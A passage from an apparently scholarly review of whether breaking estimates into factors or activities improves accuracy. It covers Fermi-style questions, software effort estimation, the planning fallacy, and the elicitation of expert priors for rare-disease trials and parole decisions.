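Random errors cancel more fully when people average several estimates of the same quantity. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked people to estimate facts about animals, such as how long a grey wolf lives. Some then made a second estimate after thinking of two similar animals they knew well. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by only about 3%, and by 1% or less when the researchers left out the people with the most extreme results.

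Estimating a probability can involve both multiplying and averaging. An interviewer might ask for the chance of serious disease in patients over 60, the chance in younger patients, and the share of patients who are over 60. The overall chance is the average of the first two answers, weighted by the third. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which business students answered 32 general knowledge questions either directly or in this way. The split answers were more accurate and changed less when students answered the same questions again. That suggests they contained less random error, which can improve accuracy even if splitting the question doesn't help people remember more. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for how random error in the separate judgements affects the combined probability.

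### Why the immigrant estimates went wrong

MacGregor and Armstrong name three conditions for factor questions to succeed. The total should be hard to estimate directly, people should make smaller relative errors on the factors than on the total, and the errors on the factors should not tend strongly in the same direction.

By people's own ratings, the immigrant problem met the first condition, because they felt they knew less about it than about any of the other five problems rated. But it failed the second, because people disagreed about each factor as much as they did about the total. Four independent factors with that much disagreement would double the spread of the answers on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly what happened. The middle half of the direct answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of those built from factors ran from about 4,000 to 550,000.

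MacGregor and Armstrong say that the errors were not independent, so the problem also failed the third condition. The true number was 2,800, so at least three quarters of the estimates built from factors were too high. One likely reason is that the factors included the population of the United States, about 250 million, which the other factors had to reduce to about one part in 90,000. People often overestimate very small shares, as the radiologists did when they estimated how often they recommended a biopsy. If someone overestimates several factors this way, the errors all push the final estimate upwards.

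People were also surprisingly bad at estimating the US population, with a median error ratio of 1.97. In practice, an interviewer could supply the real figure. But even if everyone had been wrong by that factor, in the direction that made their final answer worse, correcting it would only have reduced the average error ratio from 47 to about 24, still five times that of the direct answers.

People felt they knew almost as little about the world's wheat harvest as about Argentine immigration, but they found the harvest's factors easier to estimate than its total, and splitting the estimate into those factors reduced their error considerably. An expert's ignorance of a total is therefore not enough reason to ask about its factors. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial with about 20 people to see whether the total looks very large to them and whether they agree more closely when they work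 from factors. There may be too few specialists on a rare disease for such a trial.

### Estimating a range of values

An unsure expert may need to give a probability distribution, which states how likely different values are. Two studies from 1993 tested whether splitting the quantity improves such distributions, with conflicting results. Hora, Dodd and Hora found that factor questions gave more accurate answers for three quantities, all with at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's yearly sales in Hawaii. This fits MacGregor and Armstrong's rule about large numbers. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin found no consistent improvement in accuracy or in how often the truth fell within the ranges people gave.

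Conditions in the study by Henrion and colleagues seemed to favour decomposition, because the researchers supplied the US population and participants reported that the factors were easier to estimate than the total. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* advises splitting a quantity only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Henrion and colleagues' result suggests that confidence alone is a poor guide to when splitting will help.

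Correlated errors can also make the final range too narrow. In the earlier example with four factors, an interviewer who assumes the errors are independent would expect the total to be wrong by a factor of about 4. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error would be a factor of 9. The calculated range would then be much too narrow even if the expert had described the uncertainty in every factor correctly.

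### When people choose the factors

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually chose the factors, and people may do less well when they have to choose their own. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who broke two problems into factors themselves with 11 who received ready-made questions. The first group was less accurate on both problems, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people could learn to construct useful chains of factors for checking an estimate, but that false beliefs about the facts in a chain could seriously bias the result.

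In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) watched ten German students think aloud while solving six problems, such as estimating how many people in Dhaka use a smartphone. The students gave a quick answer, then had eight minutes to work out a better one. Their most common technique, which they used 68 times, was to replace a question with a similar one that was easier to answer. For example, one student needed the number of applications to a university in Darmstadt and used the figure for Mannheim instead. An expert who did this from memory might choose whichever case came to mind first, which would introduce availability bias into the estimate of that factor.

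The typical quick answer was about 15% of the true value, and the typical considered answer was about 85%. But the considered answers were slightly more scattered, and they were closer to the truth in only 63% of cases. The students could search the internet before giving their considered answers, so the improvement came partly from new information. These figures include corrections for misread questions and calculation mistakes. Without those corrections, the average error, ignoring direction, did not clearly fall between the quick and considered answers.

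Working in a group may help people notice mistakes in a chain of factors. In the second study of *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Argentina discussed general knowledge questions in online groups of four. Groups told to split each problem into parts made smaller errors than groups told to combine their first guesses, but the difference was small and only just statistically significant.

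In the third study, all 160 participants had to split the problems into factors, half of them alone and half in groups. Those who worked in groups gave better answers afterwards. They also used more expressions such as "too much" and "too little", and people who did so tended to make smaller errors. Colleagues may find it easier to spot what is wrong with a chain of factors than with a single guess.

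### What the gains reveal about memory

None of these experiments shows that asking about factors reduces availability bias. The researchers did not make some cases more memorable than others or test whether memorable cases had distorted the estimates. The participants were mostly students and other members of the public, who had seldom encountered enough cases to remember a useful sample.

When people estimated the number of car accidents directly, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million. One might expect overestimates if people remembered dramatic crashes too easily. They may have forgotten minor collisions, which would be a kind of availability bias, or they may have had no feeling for numbers that large, as MacGregor and Armstrong suggest. Factor questions could help in either case, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation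 is right.

Extra effort could also account for some of the gain. A commenter on the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out that splitting a question makes people think about it for longer. The 1975 results give some support to effort as an explanation. Armstrong and colleagues told one group to use the full 15 minutes, whichever version of the questions they had. That group's direct answers were more accurate than the other groups' on the film, tobacco and postcard problems, and factor questions improved its tobacco and postcard answers proportionally less. But the researchers had also changed the wording and order of the questions for that group. In the first of the Argentine studies, groups that talked for longer were not clearly more accurate, which counts against effort as the whole explanation.

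Experts probably have less to gain than these participants, because their direct answers are often much closer to the truth. The radiologists' estimate of how often they asked for more imaging had an error ratio of only 1.2. They would have had to estimate each of four independent factors to within about 10% to improve on it. Experts might gain more on very small numbers, such as the failure rate of a reliable part, but MacGregor and Armstrong did not test such numbers.

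## Software teams estimating whole projects and their parts

Software companies regularly ask experts how many hours a project will take, and can later compare the estimates with the hours people worked. Some ask for one figure for the whole project, while others ask subgroup questions about activities such as programming or testing and add up the hours. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen (2004) had professional teams try both methods on real projects.

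### Seven teams and two projects

The seven teams came from the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy. Each had an experienced project manager and one or two developers. They read the requirements for two of the company's projects they knew nothing about. Project A had taken 1,340 hours and Project B 766. Four teams estimated A by its activities and B as a whole, and the other three did the reverse. Jørgensen told the teams to compare the project with earlier ones when estimating it as a whole. They used the company's standard list of nine headings, such as meetings, design, programming and documentation, when estimating by activity.

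The table shows each team's estimates in hours. The errors are percentages of the actual hours, ignoring direction.

| Team | Whole-project estimate | Error | Activity estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,344 (B) | 75% | 1,920 (A) | 43% |
| 2 | 960 (B) | 25% | 1,054 (A) | 21% |
| 3 | 860 (B) | 12% | 1,152 (A) | 14% |
| 4 | 1,600 (B) | 109% | 1,496 (A) | 12% |
| 5 | 2,200 (A) | 64% | 1,168 (B) | 52% |
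| 6 | 540 (A) | 60% | 760 (B) | 1% |
| 7 | 1,500 (A) | 12% | 1,070 (B) | 40% |

On Project A, the average error was 45% for whole-project estimates and 23% for activity estimates. On Project B, the figures were 55% and 31%.

Seven teams are too few to prove much. Five of them estimated more accurately by activity, but at least five would do so about 23% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Team 4's estimate of 1,600 hours also had a large effect. Without it, the average error of the whole-project estimates for Project B would have been 37%, not far above the 31% for estimates by activity. Jørgensen reported no significance tests because the study was exploratory. The conditions also favoured estimating by activity, since teams had about 90 minutes for it and only 60 for a whole project, and most were not used to estimating projects as a whole.

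On Project A, the whole-project estimates averaged 1,413 hours and the activity estimates 1,406, both about 5% too high. The whole-project estimates were more scattered, but no more biased in one direction. If every team had recalled the same kind of memorable project, their errors should have been in the same direction. Availability bias could still have caused some of the scatter if the teams had recalled different memorable projects.

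### Remembering a similar project

Jørgensen recorded the discussions on video. Only Teams 3 and 7 remembered similar earlier projects and how many hours they had taken. Their whole-project estimates were both within 12% of the actual figure, and they were the only teams that estimated more accurately for the whole project than by activity. Two other teams each remembered a similar project but not its hours, and three remembered none. These five teams had an average error of 67%.

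If memory had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 21 chance that the two teams with usable memories would also be the two most accurate. This figure overstates the evidence, because Jørgensen noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. Team 3 was also accurate when it estimated activities, so it may just have been good at estimating.

The other teams did try to remember similar projects. Searching for them took up 19% of the words in the discussion of whole projects. The company's database of past projects was so hard to search that the teams recalled every similar project from memory. Four of the five unsuccessful teams then ignored their instructions, estimated some of the parts, and settled on a total by gut feeling. Their large errors therefore came partly from hurried, incomplete bottom-up estimates.

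Jørgensen suggests that people find similar parts easier to recall than similar projects. A developer may have built dozens of user screens but worked on only a few whole projects. The recordings offer little direct support for this, since the teams spent only 1% of their discussion of activities on similar parts. One team bargained between 40 and 112 hours for a set of eight screens and settled on 100, without mentioning a screen that anyone had built before. Jørgensen thinks the developers may have used such memories without mentioning them.

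Activity estimates may also have been more accurate because the activity question made teams study the requirements more closely, which is different from helping them remember ordinary cases. In the recordings, teams spent 49% of the discussion working out what the customer wanted when they estimated activities, compared with 31% when they estimated whole projects.

### Activities that nobody listed

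An estimate made by adding up a project's activities leaves out any activity the estimator forgets. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) reports an experiment in which 20 employees of a Norwegian web company estimated a project from the customer's two-page specification. The project later took 2,365 hours, and all 20 estimates were too low. The employees chose their own method. The median estimate was 937 hours for the ten who added up activities and 1,260 hours for the seven who judged the project as a whole. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

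People's jobs also influenced their choice of method. Eight of the ten project managers and programmers added up activities, compared with two of the ten designers and customer managers. The technical staff gave lower estimates on average, 830 hours against 1,345, but they may have had another reason. The company valued speed in its programmers, so a low estimate could make them look competent. Still, five participants said they had left out activities, and the company's chief project manager thought forgotten activities were the main reason for its low estimates.

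Forgotten activities could explain why adding up estimates for each activity looked better in Jørgensen's study than in this one. Jørgensen's teams mostly overestimated, perhaps because both projects were smaller than the company's usual ones and the teams' estimates moved towards the usual size. Forgetting some of the work would have lowered those estimates and brought them closer to the truth. The web company's employees already underestimated, so forgetting work would have made their estimates worse.

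The office workers who counted telephone calls month by month had the opposite problem, because their totals were too high. Six months fully cover half a year, whereas a list of activities can easily leave some out. Even the nine headings that Jørgensen's teams used had no line for unexpected problems.

In *Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003) report that 20 web employees first made individual estimates, then formed five groups and agreed on new ones. The groups' estimates were less optimistic than the individual ones and closer to the actual hours. One possible reason is that the groups thought of more activities.

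### Ranges that are too narrow

Someone who suspects that a list of activities is incomplete can give a wide range instead of a single figure. Jørgensen's teams gave a minimum, a maximum, and the probability that the actual hours would fall between them. Splitting the project into activities did not make the teams better at judging their uncertainty. With each method, the average probability was 86%, but only three of the seven ranges (43%) contained the actual hours.

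Technical knowledge did not help either. In four cases, at least one team member claimed to know very much about how to do the work. The ranges were narrower in those cases, and only one of the four contained the actual hours, compared with five of the other ten.

*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) found the same problem in advanced programming students who estimated their own working time. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% at either end of the students' estimated distributions, where only 2% should have fallen. Estimating subtasks instead of whole assignments made no difference, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits helped. *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken) reports that about 60% of the actual times fell within the students'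 98% ranges at first, and about 70% after the students received help with setting limits. Each assignment took less than a week, which left less room for surprises than in most commercial projects.

Splitting also had little clear effect on the students' best guesses. It made them more accurate in only one of Connolly and Dean's two experiments, as Jørgensen notes in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*.

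### The planning fallacy and the outside view

Low estimates are common outside software too. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the tendency to expect a task to finish sooner than similar tasks have, even when people know about the earlier delays. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) mention academics who take home a full briefcase every Friday, intending to finish all of it. In a later study that Jørgensen's review describes, Canadians expecting a tax refund said they usually filed their forms about two weeks before the deadline, but predicted that this year they would finish about a month before it. On average they finished two weeks before it, and only 30% met their own prediction.

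Kahneman and Tversky blamed optimistic estimates on the inside view, in which people imagine the steps of the task in front of them and usually imagine them going smoothly. The remedy is the outside view, which means starting from how long similar tasks have taken. This seems to contradict the advice to split a project into activities, because people form an inside view by thinking through the steps.

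Evidence from small tasks and large projects supports the outside view, which is forecasting from past outcomes. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, report that people's predictions were unbiased when researchers prompted them to use their past completion times. Basing forecasts on the results of comparable projects has also reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects, but Wiese and colleagues add that comparable projects are seldom easy to identify.

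They also distinguish the date someone finishes a task from the hours spent working on it. The planning fallacy mainly affects the date, because interruptions and other work delay the finish without adding hours to the task. The software teams estimated hours, so the planning fallacy should affect them less, and Jørgensen's teams did tend to overestimate. But hours often exceed estimates too. In Moløkken-Østvold's survey of Norwegian software projects, 76% took more effort than estimated, and the average overrun was 41%.

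An outside view based on memory may also be wrong. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, mention a rival explanation of the planning fallacy, in which people do consider earlier tasks but remember them as shorter than they were. Availability bias could also distort the estimate if the projects that come to mind are famous successes or disasters. Both problems are reasons to use written records.

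### Listing the steps before estimating

Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in studies published in 2004 that listing the parts of a task reduced the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe one study in which some participants predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Others first listed everyone they planned to buy for, and on average they predicted that it would take longer. In other studies, people listed the steps needed to format a document or prepare for a date. All of these predictions were about everyday tasks and were not professional estimates.

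In Kruger and Evans's studies, people listed the steps of a task and then estimated the whole task, so they could allow for steps they had missed. Someone who adds up the hours for each step allows no time for missed steps unless the list includes a line for them. This may be why estimates rose in those studies, while the web employees who added up activities gave lower totals than those who judged the whole project.

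Kruger and Evans could not tell whether lists make estimates more accurate or only higher, because their participants' estimates were too low to begin with. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, in *Bigger Not Better*, tested this with predictions of spending, some of which are fairly accurate even without a list. Half of the participants listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the other half listed them afterwards. The table shows average amounts in dollars.

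| What people predicted | Predicted before listing | Actually spent | Predicted after listing | Actually spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A week, first study | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week, later study | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Without lists, people's predictions for a week were much too low. Making lists corrected these predictions but made those for weekends, holidays and single events too high. The correct totals were also partly due to luck. In the first study, people bought only about half of the things they listed, so the purchases they forgot to list must have roughly balanced the listed ones they never made.

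Estimates also depend on which steps the question mentions, much as they did when researchers named rare diseases in a question about causes of death. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had 152 students estimate how long it would take to format a document. Students gave lower estimates when the question mentioned italics and bold type, which are quick to add, than when it mentioned no particular step. In another experiment, students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. They gave longer estimates when the question mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned the last, getting dressed. None of the students did the task they estimated, so it is unclear which estimates were better.

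Other researchers have failed to reproduce the benefit. Huang (2021) found that having online workers unpack a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy. Wiese and colleagues cite two earlier failures, including Connolly and Dean's, and add that listing the steps seems to help less for tasks in the distant future.

### Using a record to check a list

The two kinds of advice conflict less than they seem to, because splitting a project changes how much of it people estimate at once, while taking the outside view changes the evidence they use. A team can estimate a whole project by imagining how it will go, or estimate each activity from records of how long it usually takes.

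The poor whole-project estimates in Jørgensen's study don't count against the outside view, because most of those teams had no record to start from and the two successful teams had only two or three remembered projects each. *Read the Sequences*, a collection of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends a strict version of the outside view that ignores whatever is special about a project. The teams could not have used this version, because they needed to know a project's size and type to find a similar one.

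A company can also use its records to correct a sum of activity estimates. If its past projects took on average 1.3 times as long as their activity estimates, it can multiply the next sum by 1.3. This allows for forgotten activities and surprises without anyone having to identify them. The difficulty is choosing which past projects to use. Moløkken-Østvold's survey gives these average overruns for 42 Norwegian projects, where "flexible" means that developers delivered the software in stages or adjusted the plan as they went. The last column shows the corrected figure for an estimate of 1,000 hours.

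| Past projects used | Number | Average overrun | Corrected estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private client, flexible | 11 | −2% | 980 hours |
| Private client, fixed sequence | 13 | 40% | 1,400 hours |
| Public client, flexible | 8 | 58% | 1,580 hours |
| Public client, fixed sequence | 10 | 74% | 1,740 hours |
| All projects | 42 | 41% | 1,410 hours |

Using only past projects that closely match the new one changes the answer greatly but leaves only about ten projects to base it on. The average for all projects, 41%, would not have worked well in the two Norwegian experiments. Adding it to the average activity estimate for Project A would have raised the error from 5% to 48%. For the web project, it would have improved the median activity estimate, but only from 60% to 44% too low. Size seems to be one of the features on which to match projects, since Jørgensen and colleagues report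 that developers tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones.

Jørgensen's review recommends making a whole-project estimate and an activity estimate independently, because the first number can act as an anchor for the second. If the two are far apart and accuracy matters, the review recommends that the company collect more information or ask more experts. Otherwise, the company can take the average. Team 5 began its activity estimate for Project B with a gut feeling of more than 2,000 hours. Its final estimate was 1,168 hours, which was still 52% too high, but both members privately thought it was too low.

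The estimates from the 2004 study can be used to test this advice. Each activity estimate can be averaged with each whole-project estimate of the same project, which always came from a different team, giving twelve pairs per project.

| Average error | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-project estimate alone | 45% | 55% |
| Activity estimate alone | 23% | 31% |
| Average of the two | 24% | 43% |

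Averaging the whole-project and activity estimates was much better than using the whole-project estimate alone, but no better than using the activity estimate alone. Errors in opposite directions often cancelled on Project A, but averaging could do little on Project B because nearly every estimate was too high. Agreement between the two methods was not a reliable sign of accuracy. For Project A, Team 1's activity estimate of 1,920 hours and Team 5's whole-project estimate of 2,200 hours were both more than 40% too high.

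A whole-project estimate would be a stronger check if it were based on records instead of memory, but few companies seem to keep suitable records. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. In about 30% of the projects, developers had estimated a range of hours for each activity. Only three projects also had actual hours logged under the same activities, and the researchers still had to split and combine some of those entries to compare them with the estimates.

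## Eliciting priors from specialists for statistical analysis

Researchers planning a drug trial for a rare disease may find almost no useful records, so they elicit a prior from specialists. This means turning what the specialists know into a probability distribution that a statistician can use as the starting point for Bayes' rule. For example, the distribution might represent the belief that a drug most likely works in 70% of patients, but that 40% would not be surprising.

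The prior hardly affects the result of a trial with thousands of patients, but it can dominate a small one. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on draft guidance from the US drug regulator, notes that trials for ultra-rare diseases may need priors from experts, which biases such as overconfidence and anchoring can distort. Availability bias is another danger, because specialists in a rare disease may have little evidence besides the patients they remember.

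### A trial in a rare childhood disease

Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015) describe in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* how they elicited a prior for MYPAN, a trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa. This inflammation of the blood vessels affects about one child in a million and kills nearly all who go untreated. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer. The trial would compare it with mycophenolate, which is less likely to cause either. Doctors would prefer mycophenolate unless its six-month remission rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than cyclophosphamide's.

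A conventional trial would have needed 513 children for each drug, and recruiting them would have taken well over 30 years. The researchers expected to find 40 in four years, so they held a two-day meeting for specialists who had seen, on average, at least one child with the disease every two years. Of the 25 eligible specialists who expressed interest, 15 attended, from across Europe and Turkey.

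1. The researchers summarised the disease and the evidence on treatments, including trials in adults. They had found no randomised trials in children.
2. A statistician explained Bayesian reasoning. The specialists practised by guessing what share of 60 blocks in a jar were pink, then saw how their priors changed as volunteers drew blocks.
3. Each specialist privately answered four questions. Two asked for the most likely remission rate on cyclophosphamide and for a rate that the specialist was 75% sure the true one exceeded. The others asked for the chance that mycophenolate was better and the chance that it was worse by more than the 10-point margin.
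4. Software fitted distributions to the answers and displayed them. Specialists could change their answers until the curves matched what they believed.
5. The specialists explained their answers to the group, starting with the most extreme. They agreed on one set of answers the next morning.

Their first opinions differed widely. One specialist gave mycophenolate a 63% chance of being better and a 5% chance of being inferior, while another gave 10% and 50%.

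After the group agreed on a prior, the researchers described a finished but unpublished trial of the same two drugs in 140 patients with a related disease, 132 of them adults. The specialists judged the trial's relevance before they heard its results, which were remission rates of 74% on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate. The researchers then combined these results with the group's prior, giving them less weight than results from children with the disease itself.

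| Group's prior | Before the other trial's results | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely remission rate, cyclophosphamide | 70% | 74% |
| 90% range | 30% to 91% | 51% to 86% |
| Most likely remission rate, mycophenolate | 65% | 71% |
| 90% range | 21% to 90% | 45% to 85% |
| Patients the opinion on cyclophosphamide was worth | 5 | 17 |
| Patients per drug the opinion on the difference was worth | 39 | 48 |

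The last two rows give the number of trial patients who would have produced the same degree of certainty as the prior. They also show roughly how much of an error in the prior would remain after the trial. With 20 children on each drug, the prior for cyclophosphamide would supply 17 of the 37 patients' worth of information, so a little under half of an error would remain. The prior for the difference between the drugs would supply 48 of the 68, so about 70% would remain.

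### How a forgotten patient changes the prior

Forgetting patients could skew a specialist's private answers in the third step, and the fourth step would not reveal it. Suppose a specialist has treated ten children, seven of whom went into remission, but remembers all three failures and only four successes. The specialist would then put the remission rate at 57% instead of 70%. The software would draw a curve around 57%, and the specialist would approve it because it matches what they believe. The specialist could also overestimate the rate if they best remember the children who recovered and still come for check-ups.

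The briefing could not fully replace those memories, because the evidence on children came from studies without a comparison group. The questions also did not ask the specialists to go through their patients one by one. The group's first answers of 70% and 65% were not far from the 74% and 73% measured in the unpublished trial, but this is only a rough check. The trial's patients had a different disease, so the comparison can't show whether memory distorted the answers.

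The choice of specialists can give recent patients more influence on the prior. In *Bayesian trial of adalimumab versus secukinumab for children with juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, the nine experts who supplied the prior had to have treated the disease recently. This requirement is a sensible test of knowledge, but it also selects people with fresh cases in mind.

### Giving experts the evidence first

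Several standard procedures exist for elicitation. Morgan, Wason and colleagues reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) and found that over half used some version of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. O'Hagan, who helped to develop SHELF, describes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) a workshop on how many long-term illnesses, such as diabetes, people aged 85 and over in Britain would have in 2035. The five experts spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the relevant evidence before giving their first estimates.

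O'Hagan calls the dossier "a key tool in combating the availability heuristic" because it keeps all the evidence fresh in the experts' minds. If it gives the number of patients and the number who died, experts don't have to recall either figure. It can also reduce exposure bias by covering patients the experts never met.

The benefit depends on what the dossier contains. *Pain score distribution* used SHELF to compare two elbow operations, and its dossier consisted largely of case series with a high risk of bias. Case series, like memory, can leave out ordinary patients. SHELF asks experts to add missing evidence to a draft of the dossier, but they can add only the evidence they remember.

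O'Hagan gives a good reason to expect the dossier to help, but no experiment showing that it reduces availability bias. Morgan and colleagues also report a worry that experts will treat the elicitation as a test and try to match the dossier. Some researchers therefore tell experts that there are many good reasons to disagree with it. An expert who only repeats the dossier adds no new information, and if the statistician also includes the dossier's studies in the analysis, those studies are counted twice.

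The drug company GSK shows experts how often drugs at the same stage of development succeed. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017) write in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* that this makes experts justify any belief that their own drug has better odds. Another team set the chance of no effect at 60%, based on the usual failure rate, instead of asking experts to estimate it. This prevents experts' memories from influencing the figure, but it also discards anything they know about the particular drug.

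### Splitting the quantity

In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) report that risk analysts split quantities into parts to try to reduce availability bias, but they don't show that this works. They also class availability among the biases that tend to resist splitting, training and logic, because it comes from automatic associations in memory. Their main list of remedies for it has probability training, counterexamples and statistics, but not splitting.

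They consider base-rate neglect easy to correct by asking for the base rate and the strength of the evidence separately. That should make the expert use the base rate, but the expert may still estimate it from memory. A doctor who puts the share of serious disease at 17% when it is really 2% will give the same wrong figure when asked for it separately. Asking separately could even make the final answer worse by making the doctor rely on that figure.

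The 2035 workshop avoided this problem by splitting the quantity according to where information was available:

illnesses in 2035 = rate per person in 2012 × (1 + change in the rate) × number of people aged 85 and over in 2035

There were good data for the 2012 rate and official projections for the population, so the experts had to judge only the change in the rate. Their memories could therefore affect only that factor. This seems the safest way to use a factor question, although O'Hagan did not compare it with a direct question.

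*Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models* describes a method closer to asking about individual cases. Fourteen psychologists and nurses from the three Dutch burn centres specified how post-traumatic stress would develop in individual children, and the software averaged these courses into a prior. Experts may find it easier to describe a child than to state an average, but if severely affected children come to mind first, the average will be too high. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes a related approach in which the analyst fits a prior to samples from an expert, though a better fit cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample.

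### Discussing estimates and weighting experts

In SHELF, experts first write down their own estimates, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence the rest. They then explain their differences and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. In Delphi, another common protocol, experts stay anonymous and see summaries of each other's answers before they revise their own.

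Discussion can uncover exposure bias. Dallow and colleagues describe a GSK panel that disagreed about how many patients would respond to standard treatment. Two experts who expected a good response worked in primary care and were picturing patients who had never had the treatment, while two who expected a poor response worked in referral centres, which saw patients after the treatment had failed. The panel reached agreement when the facilitator explained that the trial would recruit the more severe patients. This explanation of the disagreement is convincing, but nobody could check the panel's new estimate against the true response rate.

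Discussion is less likely to correct a recall error that everyone shares. Suppose five doctors each remember 10 serious cases and 49 harmless ones, as did the doctor who estimated a 2% risk at 17%. Together they remember 50 serious cases and 245 harmless ones, so serious cases still make up 17% of the total.

Pooling memories works better when the task is to list possible causes. If each of five experts independently has a 20% chance of thinking of some cause, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite evidence that people produce better and more varied ideas when they work alone and then combine their ideas than when they brainstorm together. Researchers have thus tested part of this procedure for producing ideas, but not for estimating how common something is, so its effect on availability bias in an estimate remains an assumption.

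The Cooke protocol gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the facilitator already knows. O'Hagan cites two analyses in which these weights outperformed equal weights. The analysts set the weights using some seed questions and tested the predictions on others. This is good evidence that skill on one question carries over to similar ones, but it doesn't show that weighting reduces availability bias.

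Weighting can help if some experts' memories are less distorted than others' and the seed questions show whose. It can't correct an error that all the experts make in the same direction. If their estimates of a 2% risk run from 12% to 20%, every weighted average will also fall in that range. The seed answers might reveal the problem, for instance if everyone overestimated the known rates of other rare diseases. The analyst could then lower all the estimates, but Cooke's method uses the seed answers only to set weights.

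### Inferring a prior from past decisions

Instead of asking experts for a prior, an analyst can try to infer one from their past decisions. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* for rare or undesirable events that experts regularly try to prevent. Their example is a prisoner reoffending after release. A parole board considers that risk when it decides whether to release someone, so its decisions should contain information about how likely it thinks reoffending is.

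The analyst collects past decisions along with the facts recorded about each case, then fits a logistic regression:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = θ₀ + θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the board refuses parole, the *x* terms are facts such as the prisoner's age and crime, and the θ terms show how strongly each fact is linked to refusal. Because the data leave some uncertainty about the θ terms, the analyst draws 100 plausible sets of θ values for a new prisoner and calculates *p* for each set. The analyst then fits a smooth distribution to the results and uses it as the prior for reoffending.

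Falconer and colleagues modelled parole decisions using 9,580 first parole interviews in New York State. Their model matched about 80% of the decisions it had not seen. The board refused parole in 73% of cases, so the model did only modestly better than predicting refusal every time.

The larger problem is that the method treats a refusal of parole as a prediction that the prisoner will reoffend. A board might refuse everyone whose risk it puts above 20%. It would then always refuse a prisoner whose risk it put at 30%, and the analyst would infer a risk of nearly 100%. The published results include a prisoner of this kind, a 29-year-old convicted of driving under the influence. The method gives this person a 99% chance of reoffending, with as much certainty as if someone had tracked whether almost 1,200 such people reoffended. That certainty comes from the thousands of decisions analysed.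 More decisions would narrow the distribution further, even if the board had learned nothing new about reoffending.

The method avoids leading questions, and experts need no training in probability. But Falconer and colleagues accept that cognitive biases may still affect the decisions, and their model has no variable for recent events. After a released prisoner commits a notorious crime, a board might refuse to release more people for a while, much as the emergency physicians in Ly's study ordered more tests after finding an embolism. The analyst would read those refusals as evidence of higher risk.

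A brief reaction would bias a long record only slightly. If the increase of 1.38 percentage points that Ly found affected a tenth of all visits, the average testing rate would rise by only about 0.14 points. An analyst could also add a variable for the time since the last notorious crime and calculate the prior as if there had been none recently. Falconer and colleagues similarly changed only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity and found that the prior clearly changed, though they warn that ethnicity may stand in for facts missing from the records.

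A lasting bias would be much harder to find. Board members probably hear about former prisoners who commit serious crimes and seldom about those who live quietly. If this makes them too cautious every year, no period in the record would look unusual. Falconer and colleagues suggest correcting priors with known outcomes where these exist, which would at least give the analyst something to compare the board's opinion with.

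A follow-up, *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to 3,152 images of colon tissue that seven pathologists had each classified. The priors were generally less certain when the pathologists had disagreed more, as they should be. The pathologists could see each image as they classified it, so they didn't have to remember it. But they were identifying a type of growth that can turn into cancer, while the prior was supposed to give the patient's chance of developing cancer. Falconer and colleagues say that priors from decisions still need to be compared with priors from other methods.

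### Whether elicitation relies on outdated psychology

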